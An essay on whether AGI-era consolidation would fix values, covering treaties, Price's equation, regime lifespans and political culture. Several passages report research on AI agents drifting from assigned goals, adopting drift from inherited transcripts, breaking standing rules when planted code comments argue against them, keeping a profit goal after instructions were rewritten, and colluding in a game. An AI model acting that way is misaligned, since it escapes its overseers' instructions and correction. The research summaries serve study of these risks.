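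Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That might prevent an accidental war, but it is hard to reconcile with an AGI-enforced treaty, which works only if an army's AI systems can refuse a human order. A government could accept both by requiring that people and AI systems each be able to stop an attack, though neither the US nor China has proposed this.

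Agreements among companies are even narrower. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and it does not bind Chinese companies or cap anyone's computing power. That month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, came closer to addressing growth in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and then cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. A slower race could give governments time to work out how to verify an agreement, but it would not change who is ahead.

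### What would show that enforcement works

Governments could test much of this before relying on it. One country could hide a few thousand chips at home and invite foreign inspectors to find them. Both sides could then publish how long the search took and how often it failed. Rival teams could also build a small treaty-enforcing AI together while one of them tried to plant a secret loyalty in it. If skilled saboteurs kept failing even against inspectors with fewer resources, it would be more reasonable to trust a real enforcer.

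A modest treaty, such as a shared cap on the largest data centres with inspectors at each site, would be better evidence. The hard test would be whether, after a member broke the cap, the others noticed within weeks, imposed a penalty and kept the treaty alive, which the members of the naval treaties never managed. The treaty would also need to survive a member that, like Japan, grows, decides its share is unfair and has a legal way out. An agreement meant to fix the long-run balance of values could not let one member end it with two years' notice, but no great power has yet accepted a treaty limiting its own strength that it could not leave.

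## Would values change inside a consolidated order?

Even if one power won outright, or rivals signed a treaty that none of them could leave, ministries, parties, firms, religions and AI systems inside the new order could still grow at one another's expense, as the Hutterites could under a world government. The order might keep its name, borders and constitution for ten thousand years while the values of whoever ran it changed completely.

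### Selection, drift and reflection

Values inside an order can change through selection, drift or reflection. Selection works as it does between rival powers, except that the winners gain copies, money or positions. In drift, individuals' values change without their choosing it, in a way they would have rejected beforehand. In reflection, their values change through a process they endorse, such as hearing an argument and thinking it over.

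Suppose 1,000 AI administrators run a government's records offices. Half give privacy a weight of 0.8 and half give it 0.4, so the average is 0.6. The second group clears cases faster, so the government copies those administrators more often, until they outnumber the first group two to one. The average falls to 0.53, though no administrator has changed the weight it gives privacy. If every administrator then reads a persuasive report and raises its weight by 0.05, the average increases to 0.58.

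The geneticist George Price showed in 1970 that any change in an average splits exactly into these two parts:

change in average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is a holder's value, w is the number of copies the holder leaves, w̄ is the average number of copies, and Δz is the shift in the holder's value. The covariance term measures selection and equals −0.067 in the example. The other term measures change within the holders and equals +0.05.

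Consolidation was meant to end only the competition that the covariance term in Price's equation measures. Founders who want only to escape competition could be content if that term stayed at zero. Founders who want their own values to last also need the other term to stay small, and they may care a great deal whether any change came from drift or reflection. The equation cannot distinguish the two, because the difference lies in whether the holders would endorse the change.

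### Where competition could go on

Competition for the top post can continue for as long as the post exists. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood describes work with two colleagues on the succession of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. A reign was equally likely to end in any given year, however long it had already lasted, and half ended within ten years. At that rate, only about 3% of reigns would reach 50 years. The title of emperor survived throughout, through many dynasties and several periods of division.

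Officials below the top compete as well. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou reported in 2005 that China's Communist Party was more likely to promote provincial leaders whose economies grew fast, which would favour people who cared about growth. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012, finding that ties to senior leaders helped careers and that growth did not, which would favour loyalty. In either case, the party was selecting among its own members without facing a rival party.

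Habits and beliefs can also spread inside a single state without a foreign power imposing them. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that the Roman Empire had about 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and about six million in 300, growth of about 40% per decade. In 380 the emperor Theodosius made Christianity the official religion. Stark attributed the growth partly to conversion and partly to Christians having more children and surviving epidemics better, so persuasion and selection probably both contributed.

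Ending competition between states could make competition within them more damaging. An army whose generals spend its budget on villas may lose the next war, and fear of defeat gives a government some reason to stop them. Without foreign rivals, the government would have to notice and correct such behaviour by itself. Hanson worries that an order without rivals would decay, and this is one way it could happen.

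### Unified empires and competing states

Historians have compared unified empires with groups of competing states, mainly to explain why Europe grew rich. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe benefited because nothing like the Roman Empire ever returned. Stanford News' *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* explains that without an imperial monopoly, Europeans were free to experiment, compete and collaborate. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, Scheidel credits competition within states as well as between them. michaelgheller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle* quotes his conclusion that even large empires that formed only now and then were enough to derail development.

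In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr explains how political division helped protect dissenting writers in Europe. European thinkers read one another's books and letters across the continent but lived under many different rulers. A writer whom one ruler persecuted could move to another's territory and keep the same readers. Under a world government, dissenters would have no other territory to move to.

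A review in Reason, an American magazine, raises two objections to Scheidel. Habsburg Spain might have dominated Europe if it had beaten the Dutch, and the reviewer considers its failure highly contingent. It is also hard to see why Europe took more than a thousand years after Rome's fall to pull ahead if division among states drives innovation.

Scheidel's evidence covers many empires but only one region that escaped them, so nobody can be sure which feature of that region mattered. It also concerns wealth and invention more than values. If he is right, unified empires avoided some changes that rivals would have forced on them, as the dominant-power view predicts. But Rome's conversion to Christianity shows that an empire could avoid changes forced by rivals and still end up with very different values.

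### How long regimes last

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The 41 empires in his sample lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *the fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. That implies a collapse risk of about 0.45% a year and about a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. A later analysis of a larger set of states, which the website Resilience describes, found that the risk rose over the first two centuries and then stayed high.

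MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity requires a government's risk of collapse to keep falling as the government learns to protect itself. In one of these datasets the risk was constant, and in the other it rose. Premodern governments apparently did not get better at surviving with experience, though they had no AI systems to help them.

Modern autocracies have been shorter-lived. The political scientist Barbara Geddes calculated in 1999 that military regimes since the Second World War had lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. She argued that factions in a ruling party usually do better by staying together than by splitting, whereas military officers can give up power and return to the barracks. A party that includes rival factions may therefore last longer than a ruler who excludes them, but with continued competition inside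 it.

None of these studies measures values. China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so it counts as one unbroken regime, although it replaced collective farming and central planning with markets and private business. Many Chinese dynasties fell, but their successors kept the same Confucian texts. The lifespans in these studies are also weak evidence about an order run by AI, because such an order could remove many of the usual causes of collapse. Contests for posts and budgets inside past regimes are better evidence, because they did not depend on anyone growing old.

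### Whether AI agents keep their goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents keep to an assigned goal during a long task. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had to maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions. Emails and news stories then pushed it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers scored each agent's drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible) by comparing its investments with those of an agent under no pressure.

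The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a short statement of the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given a short statement of the emissions goal. Telling them firmly to ignore the other objective greatly reduced drift. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always managed this, even over more than 90,000 tokens (roughly 70,000 words), while GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 rounds.

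Arike's team suspected that the agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour. Filler text as long as the profit phase caused little drift, but a history of the agent's own meaningless replies caused more drift as it grew longer. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of the same pressure. They then gave these models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and asked them to carry on for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, and some others recognised the right goal but failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency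 room, where agents ranked patients in a queue, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

Too much consistency can also be a problem. Menon's team let some models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote their instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An order that let its citizens amend its goals by vote would need AI systems that followed the amendments.

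### What a reset copy would read

The experiment with inherited transcripts is directly relevant to the proposal to settle disputes by a vote among fresh copies of a stored AI system. A fresh copy still needs a briefing, and the values of whoever writes it may already have drifted. Suppose there is a 5% chance that drifted records have contaminated every briefing, and that each copy that reads a contaminated briefing has a 60% chance of adopting the drift. A single copy would then go wrong 3% of the time, a majority of eleven copies 3.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 4.9% of the time. Voting slightly raises the error rate here because the copies share a source of error.

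Briefing copies in different ways, as proposed, would help if the briefings came from independent archives, but much less if they only reordered the same records.

Some evidence also favours resets. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that several models behaved unsafely once they could draw on a memory of past tasks, but showed no unsafe behaviour without it. Deleting the memory would undo such a change, though it would also delete any useful experience the agent had gathered.

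Replacing the AI system with a better one creates a different problem, because the new model can interpret a goal's limits differently even when the record of the goal stays the same (*Neither Layer Alone*, 2026). An order that had to keep up with advances in AI would face this problem at every upgrade. It could use the old model to check the new one's interpretations, but the old model might not understand the cases that made the upgrade necessary.

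Some drift also has a consistent direction, which voting cannot cancel. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave programming agents 12 tasks and one standing rule, and placed comments in the code that argued for breaking it. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which put security first. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped following a privacy rule when comments argued against it. The tests used small programs and forced a choice between two options, so the exact rates mean little outside them.

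The founders of an order might welcome an AI system that insists on security. But the same experiment suggests that anyone who can write to the files the system reads might steer it by appealing to values it already holds, for instance by inventing a security threat.

### Competition and imitation among AI agents

The experiments so far test single agents, but selection among parts needs a population. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having eight agents play a game over three rounds. Each agent began with one unit of capital and chose whether to collude. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital rose by 20%, and otherwise it fell by 20%. Agents who refused kept what they had, and everyone saw the results before the next round.

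When success required four colluders, untrained agents colluded 77% of the time. Training against collusion cut this to 57% or 36%, depending on the method. But the rates climbed again over the rounds when success required only two or four colluders, because agents saw collusion succeed. When it required six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion.

The agents in this game imitated success, but success did not give them more copies or more influence. Adding either effect would introduce selection. Three successful rounds would leave a colluder with 1.73 units of capital, compared with 1 for an honest agent. If half the agents colluded and an order assigned work in proportion to capital, the colluders' share of the work would rise from 50% to 63%.

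Han's team also tested how quickly a single agent loses a trained habit. Agents could use a tool that helped with hard mathematics problems but was inefficient for easy ones. In each round, they worked on easy problems before a test on hard ones.

| Model | Used the tool on hard problems at first | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45% | 25% |
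| Qwen3-4B, trained on good and bad examples | 59% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reward to use the tool | 57% | 17% |

Using a tool is a working habit more than a value, and these small models learned only from a record of past rounds. Still, the training meant to establish the habit did little to preserve it. A reset would restore the habit, but the models would gradually lose it again on the easy problems.

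Checking each agent separately could miss a change in the whole population. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes societies of simulated people who hold repeated conversations. By the strict measure of drift, only 1.9% of them changed their values when GPT-4o played the parts, and 6.4% when a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, did. The spread of values across the population was still distorted. The drift measure compares each simulated person with their own first two conversations, so it cannot detect someone who departed from their intended profile at the start. An order would need to compare the mix of values among its AI systems with the founders' intentions, as well as each system with its own past.

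### When people and AI systems learn from each other

Values could also narrow without competition. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which AI systems learn opinions from their users, repeat them, and learn again from the users they have influenced. Users may treat the AI's agreement as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they told it.

In the paper's mathematical model, an AI system trusts each of its users to a degree λ₁, and each user trusts the AI to a degree λ₂. With N − 1 users, each round trip between the AI and its users multiplies the group's claimed certainty by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 each way, certainty roughly quadruples on each trip while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. If the multiple is below 1, the group eventually finds the truth.

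Qiu's team also used a small language model to simulate 100 people. In each of 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted an authority that summarised their own views back to them. Their views converged near one end of the range of opinion on all four political topics. The setup made some convergence likely, since nobody received evidence from outside the group.

Qiu's team analysed about 838,000 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT through a website. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages declined over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates the team could examine. Regressions on the heaviest users found a negative effect on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The team calls the evidence early and cannot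 rule out other causes.

The loop amounts to drift, since no group grows faster than the others and nobody chooses the outcome. It would also weaken selection, which depends on differences between people. If an order always reset its AI system to the original, the system could not learn from its users, so λ₁ would be zero and the loop would never start. But the order would also never learn from those users what its founders had missed.

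### If values cannot be separated from learning

An order could let its AI systems learn freely if it could store their goals in a separate, backed-up file. Resets matter mainly if an AI system's values are intertwined with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe human values as spread across many intuitions, rules of thumb and patterns of thought.

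Today's language models fit this description in part. An operator can replace a written goal by editing a sentence, but Saebo's agents sometimes followed values from their training instead. Training on one task can also change behavior on others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, it gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with code. Most of the drift experiments changed only what the model read, not its internal numbers, so they may understate the effect of continued training.

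Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an order could contain such shifts with resets, votes and limits on inquiry. It could also search a system's internal reasoning for signs of doubt about the founding principles, and redesign any system that showed them. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

The harm could be serious, because a system that had reflected well and found a mistake in its founders' views would show the same doubts. The three researchers also raise the possibility that everyone who thinks about ethics for long enough reaches roughly the same views. In that case, orders that allowed continued reflection would come to hold similar values whatever their founders had wanted, and only an order that forbade some questions could keep distinctive values. If that order also forbade new technology, it might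 be stuck on Earth until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

### Whether such an order could still learn

Organisations learn largely by trying different things, comparing the results and doing more of what works. These steps closely match the three conditions for selection, so an order that ended all internal competition would lose much of its ability to improve.

Suppose 1% of an order's AI workers hold an unusual value that makes them more productive, and the order keeps giving work to the most productive. If their numbers relative to the rest grow at a continuous rate of 10% a month, they will make up about 80% of the workforce after five years. If the order restores the original mix every month, their share will never exceed about 1.1%. Resetting each worker to its own starting state would not stop the growth, because the unusual workers would keep both their value and their larger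 share. The order would have to restore the proportions too, and would then gain nothing from knowing which workers were most productive.

One way around this is to copy methods without copying the workers who invented them. Several offices could try different ways of inspecting bridges, and freshly reset copies of the original system could study the best one and adopt it. This should work well for bridges but is riskier for policing, lending or education, where the most efficient method may be to ignore someone's consent. The reset copies would have to check each method for such problems, which takes time. A world government could accept the delay, but the members of a treaty would need rules that slowed them all equally.

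An order could also let regions keep different laws while fixing each region's share of resources. People could then see how other ways of life turned out without any region outgrowing the rest. People and AI systems would still imitate one another, and as Han's game showed, they may imitate whatever succeeds even if they would not approve of it on reflection. Still, this arrangement would preserve some of the variety that Scheidel and Mokyr think Europe benefited from.

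### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful experiment would run an organisation of several thousand AI agents for months and let it move computing power to the units with the best results. Researchers could measure each unit's values at regular intervals and use Price's equation to estimate how much of any change came from selection. They could then show fresh copies of the original system the evidence that the changed agents had seen, and ask whether the copies endorsed the new values. Widespread endorsement would suggest that the values had changed through reflection, though the evidence might have made the copies drift in the same way. Repeating the test with independently written briefings would help to distinguish these explanations.

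Testing the effect on people doesn't require AGI. Qiu's team suggests that AI companies run randomised trials with their own users, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for some people but not others. If opinions became less varied only among people whose chatbot learned from its users, that would be strong evidence for the loop.

Researchers could test whether an AI can learn without its values changing by training identical copies of one model on different subjects and comparing their answers to hard moral questions before and after. If copies that studied chemistry, law and military history still agreed, that would suggest an order could let its AI systems learn for long periods between resets. If their answers moved further apart as they learned more, the order would have to restrict what they studied or accept that its values would change.

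## Whose values would be fixed, and what political culture would contribute

If an order ended selection and kept later drift small, its founders' values would keep shaping the world long after they were gone. Some of those values would be personal, and others would come from political culture, meaning a society's inherited habits and beliefs about authority, rights, opponents and compromise. But the race to AGI might already have favoured some values over others before anyone consolidated power, depending on how fast competition selects among values.

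### How fast selection between groups works

The best-known estimate comes from New Guinea. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used anthropologists' records of how often small warring groups disappeared. By their figures, as repeated in Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. A clan typically disappeared after losing a war, when most of its members scattered and joined clans where they had relatives. Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a custom that helped groups survive would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

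A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a tenth of all groups have a custom that makes them immune to extinction, and surviving groups split to replace the ones that disappear. If a fraction x of the other groups disappears each generation, the ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − x) per generation.

| Groups that disappear per generation | Time for the custom to spread from 10% to 90% of groups |
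|---|---|
| 1.6% | about 6,800 years |
| 16.7% | about 600 years |
| 31.3% | about 290 years |

Selection of this kind would take longer than this, since no real custom gives complete immunity. Turchin also points out that most of the wars were between clans that shared a language and much of their culture. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole cultures rarely wiped each other out. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, speakers of Iranian, then Turkic, then Mongolic languages spread across thousands of kilometres.

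A ten-year transition would cover less than half a generation. At the median rate, the immune groups would rise from 50% to about 52% of the total in that time.

The amount of growth matters more than the number of years, though, because AI workers do not need 25 years to produce successors. If the leading economy grew a thousandfold during the transition, a rival whose values cut its growth rate by a tenth would end up half as large. A cut of one hundredth would leave the rival only 7% smaller. Competition would therefore select against a value that is a serious handicap, such as a refusal to use AI in the army, much more strongly than against a slightly inconvenient one.

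A contest among only two or three serious contenders would also be a crude test of values. The United States might win because of its chip designers and capital markets, and its beliefs about free speech would then prevail too. Those beliefs may have helped attract some of the chip designers, so luck and values are hard to separate.

Past selection may have done little to sort human values. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that people learn from many others at once, so a custom has no clear parent and no line of descent for selection to act on. AI systems that developers copy exactly do have a clear parent. Selection could therefore become much more precise during the transition, while the cultures entering it would be largely products of historical accident.

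### How fast competition changes promises

Competition can also change the competitors without replacing any of them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026.

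Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company kept two narrower promises to delay. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, though this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all such competitors have strong safeguards, until it matches them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

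In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to competition, but also to tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that would be very hard for one company to provide alone. Anthropic changed its promise partly because it expected competitive pressure, since according to the policy no developer had yet paused while careless rivals pressed on.

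In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news, though one rise in a share price is weak evidence about what a longer pause would cost.

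Competition can even raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when new recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. Both are Anthropic's own accounts of its influence.

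Still, a company that chooses a six-week delay when it can see the consequences commits to much less than one that promises to stop for as long as necessary. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That argument gets stronger the more people expect the winner's political culture to last forever. People who believe that consolidation will fix values therefore have an unusually good reason to keep racing, and to give up parts of their own culture that slow them down.

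Anthropic's commitment lasted less than three years. Anthropic would say its aims never changed, and it may be right, but treaties and constitutions consist of commitments.

### What a dominant power would write down

If one power won, its political culture would shape the fixed values through what its leaders wanted and what they told their AI systems to enforce. In MacAskill's Forethought essay, the dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. The AGI either runs the country or settles unclear cases for the military and police systems. MacAskill cares less about whether a particular regime survives than about whether its values do, including any procedure for revising them.

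The written text would only partly determine which values were fixed. Article 35 of China's constitution promises freedom of speech and of the press, and an AGI that enforced those words literally would dismantle the censorship system. A Chinese government that dominated the world would presumably build an AGI that interpreted the article as the Communist Party does now. Argentina modelled its 1853 constitution closely on the American one, but the two countries had different norms about what generals may do, and Argentina's armed forces overthrew six governments between 1930 and 1976.

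In MacAskill's other case, AI-enforced institutions preserve the American founders' values, and the outcome depends on which version of those values they preserve. The constitution of 1787 counted three fifths of enslaved people when dividing up seats in Congress, and it left voting to the states, most of which restricted it to men with property. An AGI that settled disputes by consulting faithful copies of Madison and Hamilton might well rule against votes for women. If it instead enforced the founders' procedure for amendments, it would uphold votes for women, as the law does today. That procedure may be more valuable than the founders' own views.

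How a dominant power treats its own citizens is an imperfect guide to how it would treat everyone else. Britain extended the vote at home during the nineteenth century while ruling India without Indians' consent. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and Chinese citizens about 17%, so most people would be outsiders if either country became dominant.

Much of political culture now consists of what officers, judges and clerks will refuse to do, even when a superior orders it. If AI systems took over those jobs, only the refusals built into them would remain. AI companies would face this problem early. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate most of the work of top research teams, developers should have controls that stop even their chief executives from bypassing the rules on how the company may use its models. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry,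 which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

### What a party would refuse to trade

In a settlement, culture would affect both what each side wanted and what it would never give up. In the first bargaining example, every split that gave A between 48% and 68% was better for both sides than war. If B's people will not accept less than half, and A knows it, A should concede half, because 50% is more than the 48% it could expect from fighting. B could hold out for as much as 52%, so a reputation for stubbornness could get it up to 20 points more than the 32% it would otherwise accept at worst.

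This works for only one side at a time. If A's people also refuse anything below 60%, the demands add up to 110%, and the two powers will fight a war they could have avoided.

People do sometimes refuse in this way. *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about possible peace deals. Some regarded the land or the refugees' right to return as sacred. Adding money to a deal made those people more hostile to it, but they became less hostile if the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Leaders may not negotiate the way people answer surveys. But if the pattern holds for leaders, offering such a group a billion extra galaxies might only insult it, and moral trade would have to begin with symbolic concessions.

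A committed minority can have this effect without leading a government. It can make compromise dangerous for the government's leaders, as Hamaguchi's assassin did after the London naval treaty.

### What secure borders would preserve

If defence became easy, each culture would last in whatever territory its holders had at the time. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 is a small-scale precedent. It let each prince in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and it allowed subjects who disagreed to leave. It excluded Calvinists, whose numbers were growing, and this helped to bring on the Thirty Years' War in 1618.

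The Peace of Westphalia, which ended that war in 1648, recognised the Calvinists. In much of the empire, it also restored rights of worship and church property to what they had been on 1 January 1624 and prevented rulers from imposing a new faith on their subjects. When the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish throne, Saxony stayed Lutheran.

The effects lasted for centuries and reached matters nobody at the time could have foreseen. Jörg Spenkuch and Philipp Tillmann (2018), in *Elite Influence?*, found that religion predicted a German constituency's support for the Nazis better than any other social or economic characteristic, and that Catholics were much less likely to vote for them. To test whether religion itself made the difference, they used the religions that princes had chosen for their territories after 1555. They attribute much of the gap to the Catholic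 bishops, who warned against the party until it took power and then withdrew their warnings.

The German princes could still lose territory to one another, and their subjects could read foreign books. Star systems light years apart might influence each other much less, and a bad choice of starting date would be harder to correct.

### How durable political culture is

*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth 2012) offers striking evidence that a culture can last without anyone enforcing it. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns, but not all, accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Among more than 300 towns that had Jewish communities at the time, those with pogroms during the plague were several times as likely as the others to have pogroms in the 1920s. They also gave the Nazis more votes, deported more of their Jews and sent more letters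 to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, so contact with outsiders may wear such habits away. A world with no outsiders would lack that influence.

Nearby towns tend to resemble one another, which can create false links between historical events and modern outcomes. Morgan Kelly (2019) showed in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that in many studies of this type, randomly generated maps predict modern outcomes about as well as the historical event does. Voigtländer and Voth partly guard against this by comparing towns with their neighbours, but their finding is about one prejudice in one country.

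Research on German reunification suggests much faster change. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state should support old, sick or unemployed people. East Germans wanted more from the state than West Germans did, but the gap was shrinking fast enough to close within one or two generations. About two thirds of the change came from people changing their minds and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

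The two results cannot both describe culture in general. A difference that halves every 25 years shrinks to less than a ten-millionth of its original size in 600 years. The East Germans had new laws, employers, newspapers and neighbours, whereas prejudice in a quiet medieval town could pass from parents to children with little to challenge it. Attitudes to welfare may also change more easily than others. In the 2025 federal election, 35 years after reunification, the far-right party Alternative for Germany won more than 30% of the vote in every eastern state except Berlin, and about 18% in the west.

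Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute the original gap to some 40 years of communist rule, which would mean that a government can remake political attitudes within a lifetime. But in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) point out that the East already had more industrial workers, more communist voters and fewer churchgoers before the country was divided.

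Political arrangements also seem to be among the less stable parts of a culture. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* compares Bantu-speaking societies in Africa with Austronesian societies, most of them on islands in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. In both, social and political organisation changed faster than practices closely tied to the environment, such as how people get food. Bad farming soon causes hunger, but a society may not notice for a long time that its inheritance system is inefficient. The study concerns institutions, though, and the beliefs behind them might change more slowly.

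A regime can destroy a culture instead of waiting for it to fade. MacAskill's examples include the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 people to destroy the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. After AGI, rulers might be able to eliminate a culture without violence by choosing the preferences of every new mind. They could preserve an inherited culture exactly or replace it in a generation, so how long it would last under ordinary conditions would hardly matter.

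Values could become fixed without a dictator. MacAskill suggests that people might face strong social pressure to modify themselves so that they could never hold views their community finds abhorrent. Each person might choose this freely, and a free society could in this way make its current opinions permanent without voting on it.

If eight billion people lived among 800 billion AI systems and all of them could vote, people would cast about 1% of the votes. The culture of the few thousand people who designed the AI systems would have more influence on the outcome than the culture of any nation.

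### Who tends to take power

Even a country's typical values may be a poor guide to its ruler's. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote in Russia's election of November 1917, shortly after seizing power, and closed the new assembly after a single sitting. The Nazis never won more than 37% in a free national election. Both parties were committed minorities with divided opponents.

MacAskill claims that people with sadistic or psychopathic traits are more likely to become dictators. If so, such dictators could be common even if the traits are rare. If 2% of people had the traits and were 20 times as likely as others to seize power, they would make up 29% of those who did. Nobody knows the true multiple. The psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal asked historians and people who knew the regimes well to complete personality questionnaires about Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim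 Jong-il, and all three scored high for sadism and paranoia. But the scores are based on other people's impressions of three men already notorious for cruelty, with no comparison group of mild or failed dictators.

Cruelty is also different from fanaticism, by which I mean certainty about a cause and refusal to compromise on it. A cruel dictator who is cynical may still accept a good offer, whereas a fanatic may refuse every offer even if he is gentle in private. The fanatic is perhaps more likely to want his values fixed permanently.

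People other than fanatics have that motive too. As MacAskill observes, a liberal may fear that an open future would let fascists take over, and self-interest might be enough for leaders who expected to live for thousands of years.

A settlement would limit what a cruel party could do outside its own share. If a cruel regime held 5% of the world's resources, a treaty would let it keep 5%. If the powers fought instead, and each one's chance of winning everything equaled its share, the regime would have a 5% chance of taking the whole, so its expected share would be the same. If ruthlessness doubled its odds relative to the others, its chance would be nearly 10%, and the treaty looks better.

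But the treaty would also protect the regime from its neighbours for as long as the treaty lasted. Someone who thinks one region of torture outweighs 19 flourishing regions of the same size would consider this settled world no better than an empty one. Such a person would care a great deal about the terms, above all whether they banned torture everywhere and whether they let people leave, as the Peace of Augsburg let religious dissenters do.

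### Whether rulers would think again, and agree

It would matter less who won if the winner eventually reflected and reached the same conclusions as everyone else. MacAskill thinks dictatorship makes long reflection less likely, though still possible. Assadi distinguishes several ways preferences might converge. Disagreements might turn out to be mostly about facts, which better science could settle. There might be moral truths to discover. Or, even without such truths, people who reflected for long enough might come to want similar things.

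The first of these has some support, since many political quarrels involve predictions about what a policy will do. But a ruler who enjoys other people's pain is not mistaken about the facts. Moral truths would help only if those who discovered them also cared about them, and a ruler could fully understand that torture is wrong and still torture people.

Professional philosophers have reflected for a long time without converging. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, *Philosophers on Philosophy*, the three main families of moral theory (which put consequences, duties or character first) each attracted roughly a third of respondents. However, philosophers agree much more about particular cases than about theories, and AI advisers could provide far more time for reflection than the few thousand years philosophers have had.

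*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith 2024) gives a different reason for doubt. Many researchers fear that a small flaw in an AI system's values would lead, given enough power and reflection, to a future that people would find worthless. Carlsmith asks why small differences between people's values would not have the same effect.

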